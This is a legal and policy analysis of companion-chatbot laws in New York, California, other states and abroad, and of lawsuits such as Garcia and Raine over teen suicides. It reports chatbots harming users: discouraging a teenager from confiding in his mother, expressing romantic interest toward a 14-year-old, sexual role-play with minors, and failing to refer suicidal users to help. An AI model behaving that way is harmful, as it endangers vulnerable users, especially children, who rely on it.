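Parents cannot see the data an app sends to advertisers or a chatbot's replies. In the games case, a public agency measured the outcome itself and would not lose fees by reporting a bad result. The privacy programmes, however, left most of the checking to organisations that the members paid. A certification scheme for chatbots would have the same weakness if companies could choose and pay their own testers, even if a regulator had approved the standard.

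## What the laws require

New York and California now require by law some of the safeguards that chatbot companies have promised voluntarily. A company that breaks its own safety promise usually risks little more than bad publicity. New York's first companion chatbot law took effect on 5 November 2025 (DeFiore, *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*), and California's SB 243 followed on 1 January 2026. In September and October 2026, the governors of both states signed stricter laws to protect minors. California's, SB 1119, is officially named Adam's Law, after Adam Raine.

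The table compares the four laws. An operator is the company that offers the chatbot to users.

| Provision | New York, 2025 | California, SB 243 | California, SB 1119 | New York, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Those designed to simulate a relationship | Those capable of meeting social needs | Same as SB 243 | Almost any generative chatbot |
| Self-harm | Detect it and refer users to crisis services | Prevent such content and refer users to crisis services | For minors, also a parental alert or a direct route to a helpline | No output to minors that promotes or facilitates it |
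| Sexual content | No rule | No explicit images for known minors, and no urging them to have sex | No obscene material or romantic interest towards minors | No sexually explicit output to minors |
| Role of age | None | Extra duties if the operator knows a user is a minor | Operator checks age signals or treats everyone as a minor | Operator must establish that a user is an adult before lifting the limits |
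| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Injured users | Public prosecutors and harmed children | Attorney general |
| Money at stake | Up to $15,000 a day | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Up to $5,000 per child, or $15,000 if intentional, plus damages | Up to $25,000 per violation |
| Start | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Mostly 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

Carpenter Wellington's *New State AI Companion Chatbot Laws Impose Safety Standards* is the source for the daily penalty under New York's first law. The other penalties are in the statutes.

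### Which chatbots the definitions catch

Adam Raine used ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not sell as a companion, so whether these laws would have covered him depends on a few words in their definitions.

New York's 2025 law is the narrowest. Under the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), an AI companion simulates a sustained human-like relationship by retaining information from earlier sessions, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The definition joins these criteria with "and", so a chatbot that never asks an unprompted question about feelings arguably falls outside it, even if a user repeatedly tells it that they want to die. The law also exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed for" efficiency, research or technical assistance. OpenAI could argue that this exemption covers ChatGPT, and Fraser and colleagues consider the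 question open.

California defines a companion chatbot by what it can do. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers any chatbot "capable of meeting a user's social needs" that can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts a bot "used only for" purposes such as customer service or productivity, but ChatGPT has other uses. ZwillGen's *California Takes the Lead on AI ‘Companion Chatbot’ Regulation* (2025) presumes that the law reaches most general-purpose models. Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect* (2026) describes a narrower group of chatbots "designed to" engage users socially. The word "capable" in the statute favours the broader reading, though a court could disagree.

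New York's 2026 law drops the relationship test. It applies to any generative AI system that converses in natural language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", according to the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026). A customer service bot is exempt only if it cannot respond on other topics. Many shops build their help bots on general-purpose models, so a shop could lose the exemption if its bot will also discuss unrelated topics, such as a customer's divorce.

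The table applies the three definitions to five products. The entries follow from the wording, and no court has to agree with them.

| Product | New York, 2025 | California | New York, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| ChatGPT | Unclear | Probably covered | Covered |
| Help bot that can discuss only a shop's orders | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Help bot that will also discuss a divorce | Probably exempt | Unclear | Covered |
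| AI game character that can discuss only the game | Probably not covered | Exempt | Covered |

Whether a law covers chatbot characters in games depends on how it is drafted. California exempts a game character if it cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or explicit sex, or hold a conversation on anything else outside the game. New York has no exemption for games, and its 2026 law bars a chatbot from suggesting to a minor that it is a living character, real or fictional. Read literally, that rule would bar a talking wizard in a children's game from claiming to be a wizard.

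### The duties already in force

The two laws now in force have similar requirements on suicide. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation or expressions of self-harm and to refer the user to a crisis service. California bars operators from running a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a crisis referral, and the operator must publish its details.

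These duties cover only a small part of a good reply. Neither law requires a chatbot to ask whether the user is thinking about suicide, to encourage them to contact someone they trust, or to continue the conversation. A chatbot that answered every mention of suicide with a hotline number and then changed the subject would probably comply. Because California's protocol is meant to prevent certain content, it could even push a nervous operator towards designing a chatbot that does this.

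Both laws also depend on the user expressing suicidal ideation or self-harm. Peart and colleagues point out that this leaves out distress that emerges indirectly and gradually, so an operator could obey the law and still miss every user who only hints at distress.

The rules on sexual content are weaker still. New York's 2025 law has none. California's SB 243 requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from showing sexually explicit images to a user known to be a minor, or directly telling them to engage in sexually explicit conduct. It does not mention or clearly forbid written role-play in which the chatbot describes a sexual act with the child, although other laws may forbid it. Such role-play was the main complaint about Character.AI.

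Both states also require reminders that the user is talking to a machine. Counsel Stack's *Notifications* (2026) reproduces New York's rule, which calls for a notice at the start of a conversation (no more than once a day) and at least every three hours after that. California's three-hour reminder is for users known to be minors and must also suggest a break. Fraser and colleagues think these notices are cheap enough to be worthwhile but unlikely to do much, because people can become attached to a chatbot even when they know it is a machine.

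California's extra duties apply only when the operator "knows" that the user is a minor, and SB 243 does not define that word. A companion statute, AB 1043, should make it harder for operators to claim they didn't know. As ZwillGen explains, it requires operating systems and app stores to collect users' ages and send each app a signal with the user's age range. The app's developer must generally rely on that signal unless it has its own "clear and convincing" information that the user is a different age. If a user registered as 19 repeatedly says he is 13, that might meet the test. Developers must request the signal for apps that people download, so the duty may not apply when a teenager opens the chatbot in a browser.

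Injured users enforce SB 243 by suing. Because the minimum award is $1,000 for each violation, a user who proved injury from 40 missed referrals could claim $40,000 without showing any financial loss.

### Adam's Law

California's legislature passed SB 1119 by 39 votes to 0 and 64 to 4, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. The full text (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, so the law probably covers ChatGPT.

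An operator can either check the age signals from app stores and operating systems or give every user the protections required for children. An operator that bars minors altogether avoids most of the law's requirements and only has to publish a description of how it checks ages. Some companies may find that cheaper than making a chatbot safe for teenagers.

An operator that admits minors must assess the risks before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. The assessment must summarise the operator's tests for several kinds of harm, including foreseeable physical harm and severe psychological harm, and cite the public benchmarks and research it consulted. An operator that used only public benchmarks must justify that choice. The operator must then take reasonable steps against the risks it found and publish a child safety policy. The law sets no maximum failure rate, so an operator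 that found a 25% failure rate would have to argue that its response was reasonable.

The law's default limits on use are stricter than anything in SB 243. A minor can chat for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day across all of an operator's companion chatbots. Notifications and memory of earlier conversations are off by default, with some allowance for users aged 16 and over. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. If most parents never link an account, as the children's advocate Josh Golin believes, the defaults will stay in place for most teenagers.

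The limit applies to every type of conversation with a chatbot, so two hours of algebra with ChatGPT could use up a teenager's time for the day. The text makes no exception for someone who starts to talk about suicide in the last few minutes. An operator could, and surely should, show a helpline when it cuts the conversation off, but the teenager would still lose access to the chatbot they had chosen to confide in. The limit is also per operator, so a teenager can switch to another company's chatbot.

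### When parents must be told

If an operator decides that there is a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, California's law requires it to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a quick way to connect with the 988 crisis line or an equivalent, or do both. An operator that always chose the helpline would comply without alerting any parent in advance. The law is therefore looser than Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, which says that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

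Operators have a firmer duty after serious harm. If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously injured themselves because of conversations with its chatbot, it must notify a parent, if practicable, and must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. Those records will be valuable to families who sue, since the company can no longer routinely delete them.

The rules on alerts address two problems that came up in Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT for Teens. An operator may choose to alert a parent before any serious harm occurs, but only if the alert does not risk serious harm to the child. That would protect a girl like the invented Amara, whose father was abusive, if the reviewers recognised the danger. The operator must also tell the child when it is notifying a parent, and warn children with linked accounts beforehand that it may do so, so ChatGPT could no longer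 properly assure a teenager with a linked account that it would never contact their parents.

### Forbidden replies, audits and penalties

SB 1119 requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour when the user is a child. These include encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, expressing romantic interest, claiming to have emotions, giving praise out of proportion to the context, encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and discouraging the child from telling a suitable adult about a health or safety concern. The law explicitly allows age-appropriate information about abuse and neglect, which should reduce the risk that a filter will block a child who is trying to report it.

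Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation. If one negligent failure affected 10,000 children, the maximum would be

10,000 × $5,000 = $50 million.

OpenAI could pay that amount, but Character.AI almost certainly could not have. A harmed child or their parent can also sue for actual damages over failures involving the crisis protocol, default settings or forbidden replies, among other things. Unlike SB 243, which sets a $1,000 minimum, SB 1119 sets no minimum for damages, and it counts emotional harm only if the distress is serious.

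Independent audits come much later. Existing operators must have their first by 1 January 2029 and another every two years after that. The public will see only a high-level summary. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, which seems a serious weakness. Character.AI would fall far below that threshold even if it earned as much every month as in its best month, which would come to about $64 million a year. Unlike OpenAI and Google, the small companion apps that performed worst in tests will therefore avoid audits for years. Start-ups can fairly object to the cost of an audit, but an exemption based on how many children use the product would fit the risk better than one based on revenue.

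SB 1119 repeals SB 243's special duties towards minors, including the break reminders and the limits on explicit images. It doesn't delay the repeal, so under California's usual rule the repeal takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacement duties don't start until 1 July. On a plain reading, companies that run companion chatbots in California will have no special duties towards minors under either law for those six months, except the rule on establishing age. The crisis protocol will still apply to all users, and a company that removed its teenage safeguards during that time would risk legal action under other laws.

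### How SB 1119 changed on the way

An earlier bill, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. No company can guarantee that a language model will never do this. Newsom vetoed the bill in 2025. In his veto message, quoted in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, he promised to protect children without effectively banning the technology for them.

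OpenAI and Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, then proposed a ballot measure together, but paused it after child-safety groups criticised the plan to bypass the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026) describes how SB 1119 and a parallel bill, AB 2023, built on that proposal. It also records that several children's groups asked for stronger terms, while a coalition led by the state's chamber of commerce objected to duties it considered prescriptive and burdensome. The coalition's letter, CalChamber's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), called the bill a step in the right direction but opposed it unless amended.

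In April, AB 2023 required annual audits, gave qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data, and allowed punitive damages. By default, it also required an alert to a linked parent within 24 hours if a child's account showed a substantial risk of harm. The final SB 1119 requires audits every two years, omits researchers' access and punitive damages, and makes the alert one of two options. Most of these changes suit the industry, and OpenAI supported the final law. The change to alerts may have had a better reason, since an automatic message to every linked parent would have reached some abusive ones. The loss of researchers' access is harder to defend, because outsiders will need that data to find out whether the law works.

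### New York's twelve banned features

New York's second law bans 12 chatbot features for minors rather than prescribing protocols. A chatbot may not suggest that it is human or has feelings, claim a personal or professional relationship with the user, offer personal opinions, flatter, or encourage secrecy. It also may not produce sexually explicit content or output that promotes or facilitates suicide or self-harm.

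The operator may lift these limits only after using an approved method to establish that the user is an adult. A typed date of birth is enough to show that a user is a minor, but not that they are an adult. The operator must offer more than one method, and at least one must either avoid government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator. The limits still apply to adults in New York who refuse every check.

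Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 28 October 2026, 65 days before it takes effect. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, notes that companies have little time to prepare. Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, called it the strongest law of its kind in the country (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, told Levy that several categories are broad or undefined, and asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

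Her worry seems justified. "I think your second paragraph is stronger" is arguably a personal opinion, and a teenager who asks for help with an essay needs to hear it. California bans only flattery that is excessive for the context, but New York sets no such threshold.

Two of the bans could interfere with good crisis care. One prohibits unprompted questions about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response. If a teenager mentions not eating or sleeping, a company could argue that asking how the teenager is doing is a direct response, but a cautious lawyer might advise against the question.

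The other ban stops the chatbot from using anything a minor said about their health more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. OpenAI's safety summaries seem to fall clearly under this rule. California's law also limits memory, but it exempts information needed for a child's safety. New York's attorney general can issue regulations under the state's law, and a sensible first step would be to explain how these two bans apply in a crisis.

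Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and can ask a court to order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. A court must also hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they structured themselves to avoid liability and this would prevent the state from recovering what it is owed. This would reduce the judgment-proof problem when a subsidiary has no assets but its parent company is rich, though not when a small app company has no rich parent.

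### Other states and Google's part in their bills

*Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) lists 11 states that had passed chatbot laws by June 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. The table compares four of them.

| State | Law | Start | Notable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | Crisis protocol; limits on romantic bonds and other manipulative techniques with minors; private suits under consumer protection law |
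| Oregon | SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | Crisis protocol; limits on techniques that prolong use; private suits |
| Nebraska | LB 525 | 1 July 2027 | Concerns "conversational" AI, not only companions |
| Idaho | S 1297 | 1 July 2027 | Closely follows Nebraska's law |

Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) explains the crisis protocols in the two states' laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* describes both laws as more detailed and interventionist than SB 243. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes the limit on romantic bonds and also lists begging for gifts to keep the relationship going as a banned technique. WashU Law lists the start dates, and Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) notes the link between Idaho's law and Nebraska's.

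The resemblance is probably not a coincidence. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examined bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska in March 2026 and found that all six closely resembled Oregon's law, with similar changes that favoured companies. Five exempted chatbots built into another service, which could cover Meta's assistant in Instagram or Google's in its other products. The bills also limited who could sue, in some cases to the attorney general alone, and narrowed the duties towards minors, for example to cases where the company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" of a user's age.

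Google publicly supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing. This is good evidence that Google influenced the bills, but it does not prove that Google wrote them. Neither the company nor the sponsors answered Transformer's questions about Google's role. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google, said he had seen no model bill but that Google had been consistent about what it wanted.

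There is a reasonable argument for the narrow wording on age. Bagchi said even Hawaii's version could push companies to verify everyone's age or collect more data about users' behaviour. The exemption for chatbots inside another service is much harder to justify, because a suicidal teenager needs the same protection whichever app the chatbot is in. Critics also fear that weak laws will be hard to replace. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance told Transformer that legislators would feel they had "fixed the problem" while the protections were still missing.

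Colorado, Georgia, Idaho and Nebraska had passed chatbot laws by June, though legislators may have changed the bills' wording after March. Arizona's governor vetoed the bill there, and Hawaii's governor had not yet decided on that state's bill, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

### Federal action

The federal government has so far done more to gather information than to set rules. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test their companion chatbots, make money from them and limit harm to children. Companies must answer such orders, but the orders do not require them to change their products.

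Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify every user's age. A rival proposal, the CHAT Act, would let minors use companions with a parent's consent. The GUARD Act would better protect children from neglectful parents, but it would also take the choice away from careful ones. In late October 2026, Levy still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

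The Trump administration has been more active in trying to restrain the states. Perkins Coie reports that an executive order authorises several federal agencies to issue guidance on overriding state AI laws. The president cannot repeal a state statute himself, so Congress would have to pass a law that overrides it, or a court would have to find that it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. The December 2025 order also tells the officials drafting a federal law not to propose overriding state protections for child safety. That should protect Adam's Law and New York's ban, at least from that proposal. The crisis referral duties in the two older laws are less secure because they protect adults as well.

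### Australia, Europe and China

Australia's code, which took effect in March 2026, applies to services that can generate harmful content, whatever their makers call them, so it does not need to define what counts as a companion. Under the code, as Fraser and colleagues describe it, each provider assesses the risk that its system will produce restricted material, such as explicit sexual content or material about self-harm. If the risk is high, the provider must use age assurance and monitor how well it works. If the risk is medium, the provider can choose between age assurance and safeguards against such output, which it must test and update.

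Unlike the American laws, the code also covers platforms that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. These platforms must handle complaints, report to the regulator, eSafety, and require their customers to comply. This gives Australia some control over small developers who build a companion app on a freely available model. The code is a form of co-regulation, with penalties of nearly A$50 million. Its weakness is that it concentrates on harmful content. A chatbot that gradually persuades a lonely 15-year-old to stop seeing friends might never produce any restricted material.

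Britain's Online Safety Act is strong, but Peart and colleagues report that general-purpose assistants have so far fallen outside its definitions. Parliament wrote the Act mainly for search engines and for services on which users share content with one another, which is why Ofcom could investigate X when people posted Grok's altered photographs there. A private conversation in which a chatbot discusses suicide with one person may involve neither sharing nor search. If Parliament extended the Act to general-purpose assistants, their providers would have to reduce content that promotes suicide or encourages serious self-harm.

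The European Union's AI Act treats most companion chatbots as low-risk. Fraser and colleagues describe the main duty, in Article 50, as basic transparency, which means telling people they are dealing with a machine. A separate article bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age or disability in ways that cause significant harm. This ban could apply to a chatbot that manipulates a child, but regulators would have to prove both the exploitation and the harm. Europe has no rule as specific as New York's, which requires chatbots to refer suicidal users to a helpline.

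Italy acted against Replika without a chatbot law. Its data protection authority based its 2023 order against the app on the EU's general privacy rules, and in 2025 it fined Replika's maker, Luka, €5 million. Privacy law let the regulator act years before most legislators had considered companion chatbots. But it governs what a company does with personal data, so it offers little help when a chatbot responds badly to a suicidal user whose data the company processes lawfully.

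In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI that included the most demanding requirement for responding to a crisis. If a user explicitly talked about suicide or self-harm, a staff member would have to take over the conversation and notify a guardian or emergency contact. The draft also required a guardian's consent before a minor could use AI for emotional companionship, and a reminder after two hours of continuous use. A human takeover might help where a hotline number would not, but some people might stop confiding in the chatbot. Based on OpenAI's estimate, a service as large as ChatGPT would also need enough staff to handle roughly 1.5 million users a week.

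### What anyone can measure so far

Most of the chatbot laws are too new to have a record of enforcement. The largest state action yet, a suit that eight states brought against OpenAI in October 2026, relies on older consumer protection laws, according to Levy.

Independent tests suggest what an enforcer might find. ChatGPT for Teens left a hotline out of some replies about suicide and self-harm, and the companion chatbots in MIRROR-Eval rarely gave crisis referrals, although New York and California already required them. Neither result proves a violation, because the testers scored the chatbots' replies and may have missed notices elsewhere on the screen, and because the two laws protect only users in those states. Still, an attorney general's office could repeat either test very cheaply with local accounts and full screenshots.

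California's SB 243 will produce the first official figures. From July 2027, it requires each operator to report how many crisis referrals it issued in the previous calendar year, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data. These counts will be easy to misread. Suppose two services each have 1,000 users at risk. One refers 900 of them and nobody else. The other refers 500 of them and 5,000 people who are in no danger. The second service would report 5,500 referrals and the first only 900, even though the second missed 500 people at risk and the first missed 100.

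The reports would be more informative if they included an estimate of missed cases from a random sample of conversations. SB 243 requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", and the state could reasonably interpret that to include such a sample. Without one, an operator could improve its published figure just by showing the hotline number more often.

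## What lawsuits can and cannot make companies do

Bereaved families could sue before these statutes existed because their claims rest mainly on tort law, the general rules on who must pay when carelessness or a defective product injures somebody. But to win, a family has to prove much more than that a chatbot left out a hotline number.

### The claims

Families' lawyers usually combine several claims, including defective design, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. In California, a family claiming defective design must show that the design was a substantial factor in the death, but not that the company was careless. The family then wins if the design was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if the company fails to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

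The petition filed with *Order re* (Superior Court of California, 2026) lists the ChatGPT features that several families blame, including its memory for intimate details, humanlike empathy, flattery and constant availability. Some of these are awkward targets for a lawsuit because they also help users. OpenAI's safety summaries depend on ChatGPT carrying warning signs over from earlier conversations, and many people turn to a chatbot because it answers at three in the morning. A company that removed memory to protect itself in court might miss more people at risk.

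A language model also has no broken part to show a jury, and it can answer the same message well one day and badly the next. Families may have a stronger case if they criticise the software around the model. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that Adam Raine's parents allege OpenAI had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If so, they can point to a safer design that was already available.

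OpenAI calls ChatGPT a software-based service, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, generally applies to products, not services. Consumer and children's groups have written a model bill that would classify chatbots as products. Legislators in Arizona and Vermont had introduced versions by February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026).

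A plaintiff claiming failure to warn must show that the company knew or should have known about a danger and that its warning was inadequate, and must give some reason to think a better warning would have changed what happened. Parents who would have taken their child's phone away if properly warned have a plausible case. The claim is harder for the parents of an adult to make, such as those of Zane Shamblin, who was 23. *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (McGuireWoods, 2025) reports that his parents allege ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o.

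To prove negligence, the family must show that the company owed the user reasonable care, fell short of it and thereby caused the death. Tests of rival products help show that the company fell short. If its companion app almost never refers suicidal users to help, and general-purpose chatbots do so most of the time, the company will struggle to argue that it took reasonable care.

A wrongful death claim lets close relatives seek compensation for their own loss, but they must prove an underlying fault. A separate "survival" claim covers what the dead person could have sued for.

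### Proving that the chatbot was a cause

All of these claims require proof of causation, usually that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. American courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that relieved others of responsibility, with exceptions such as when the defendant had a duty to prevent it. Families argue that suicide was the very danger the safeguards should have addressed.

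The standard of proof can produce odd results. Suppose that 100 users of a chatbot with poor safeguards die by suicide, and that 70 of them would have died even with good ones. The chance that the poor safeguards made the difference in any one case is

1 − 70/100 = 30%.

Suppose 100 people die after using a chatbot with poor safeguards, and 70 of them would have died even with good ones. If each family must show that the poor safeguards more likely than not caused the death, and has only these statistics, all 100 families lose, although the poor safeguards caused 30 of the deaths. If only 40 would have died with good safeguards, the chance that the poor ones caused any given death is 60%, so all 100 families win and the company pays for 40 deaths it did not cause. Statistics alone are enough only if the poor safeguards more than doubled the risk of death, and nobody has measured that for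 any chatbot.

Families therefore rely on the chat transcripts. A reply that discourages a teenager from confiding in his mother is much better evidence than a national average, but a jury still has to guess what he would have done without it, and the company will blame other things in his life.

### Garcia and the question of speech

In October 2024, Sewell Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, along with its founders and Google. The company asked the court to dismiss the case under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Courts had rejected similar claims about other media on that ground.

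Judge Anne Conway let most of the case against Character AI proceed in May 2025. Courthouse News quotes her as writing that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She was "not prepared" to hold that they were "at this stage", but she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's output, according to WUFT (2025). She left open whether that output is speech, so Courthouse News overstates the decision when it reports that she ruled language models are not speech. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, stresses the words "at this stage" for that reason.

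Conway also limited her ruling on product liability. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for those about "ideas or expressions" within it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. A claim about a missing age check fits fairly clearly in the first category, but one about a declaration of love to a 14-year-old is harder to place, because the declaration is an expression that the app's design made likely. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that Conway dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

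*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the American free-speech group FIRE, calls the judge's First Amendment analysis cursory. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* sets out the serious worry behind that complaint, that a government could forbid chatbots to express political views it dislikes if their output has no protection. But a court could protect political answers and still hold a company liable for ignoring a child's suicidal messages, much as a publisher's right to print an adults-only book doesn't excuse a shop that sells it to a child.

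A higher court might have drawn that line, but defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. Google and Character.AI settled in January 2026, almost two years after Sewell's death, on terms they did not publish. The settlement spared the family a trial, but it left other companies with one trial judge's preliminary view, which no other court has to follow.

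### Raine and OpenAI's defence

The Raines describe their son Adam's death as "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" in a complaint quoted by the Daily Journal. OpenAI responded in November 2025 that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT did not cause it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company cited ChatGPT's 100 or more referrals to help and Adam's messages about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used the chatbot.

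His history is relevant to cause but is a weaker answer to the charge of poor design, since people with such a history most need the safeguards. The 100 referrals help both sides. They show that ChatGPT did not simply ignore him, but they also suggest that its software repeatedly detected the danger while the conversations continued, which would make it hard for OpenAI to argue that it could not have known. OpenAI makes that argument in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

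In February 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped the Raines' case with 11 others against OpenAI so that they could be handled together. OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it, presumably because they had sued first and did not want to wait for the rest. The judge put all 12 cases on hold and barred new motions over evidence until a trial judge took over. Coordination saves each family from fighting alone for the same documents, but slows down the family that was furthest ahead. In October, lawyers filed four more suits that they expected to join the group, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. One of them concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs.

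Coordinating lawsuits in California's state courts does not bind federal courts. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April a federal judge refused to pause a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. A state court is already considering ChatGPT's part in the mother's death, so the two courts may reach different conclusions about the same man's conversations with the chatbot.

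### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. For example, it protects Facebook when a user posts a libel. This protection is harder to apply to a chatbot's replies, because the company's own model generates them and the law does not protect a company that helped create the content. Character.AI could argue that users wrote many of its characters, but those users did not write the characters' replies.

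The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) found in April that courts had mostly decided the chatbot cases without discussing Section 230, because the plaintiffs challenged the design of the system rather than the publication of someone else's words. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, therefore overstates the rulings by reporting that courts have rejected Section 230 for chatbots.

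Two related rulings make Section 230's protection look weaker. In *Bouck*, a case about advertising, a court let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's generative AI tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that this was an early ruling that binds no other court. In August 2026, the federal appeals court for the western states held that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Masnick and Beadon object in *Section 230 stories* that the law's main value was in ending bad cases early. The same ruling could give a family with a good case a better chance of seeing the company's internal files before any judge decides whether Section 230 applies.

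Juries have also begun to accept design claims against social media. In March 2026, a California jury held Meta and YouTube liable for a young woman's addiction. A few days earlier, a New Mexico jury had decided that Meta did too little to keep predators away from children, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that Meta asked the California judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that the woman was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms. A chatbot company could hardly make the same argument, but a defect in a language model is harder to show a jury than an endless feed.

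In *Walters*, a Georgia court in 2025 rejected a defamation claim against OpenAI over false statements by ChatGPT, partly because the company had warned users about errors and worked to reduce them. Under that reasoning, companies could reduce their liability through disclaimers as well as real safety work. A notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes might persuade a reader to check a fact, but it is unlikely to do much for a suicidal 15-year-old.

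### When a state sues

In January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue Character.AI, over children's exposure to sexual conduct, exploitation and substance abuse. Pennsylvania has also sued the company. Florida sued OpenAI in June and asked the court to hold the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. On 14 October, eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI that share long passages. Texas sued OpenAI and Altman the same month, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

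These suits rely heavily on consumer protection law, so a state that proves a claim was misleading doesn't also have to prove that the chatbot caused a particular death. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, including its app's age ratings of 12 and over or 13 and over. A state can ask for penalties and an order to change the product, and its settlements are usually public. Several states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, which they can prove from the company's records.

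Deception claims make some voluntary promises enforceable, but they also give companies a reason to promise less. A prosecutor has a stronger case against a company that publishes a precise target for alerting parents and then misses it than against one that says only that it cares about families.

### What changed after the suits

| Product change | Suit | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI adds suicide prevention resources, October 2024 | *Garcia*, filed the same day | Strong |
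| OpenAI plans better blocking and easier access to emergency services, August 2025 | *Raine*, filed the same day | Fairly strong |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors, November 2025 | Several families' suits | Moderate, since regulators and senators were pressing too |
| OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 | More than 20 suits pending against OpenAI by June | Weak, given nearly 100 state bills |

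AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* confirms the timing of Character.AI's resources. No company designs and tests such features in a day, so the work must have started earlier, perhaps because the company expected to be sued. OpenAI's announcement is instead persuasive because the company promised to refine how ChatGPT blocks content, which is exactly what the Raines were complaining about.

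Lawsuits do not always lead companies to fix the cause of the harm. Character.AI faced the best-known suits over teenagers and responded by removing minors. This reduced its legal risk but did not make its chatbots' replies safe for the remaining users. In MIRROR-Eval, published in 2026, its characters were still among the worst performers with simulated suicidal users, some of them adults.

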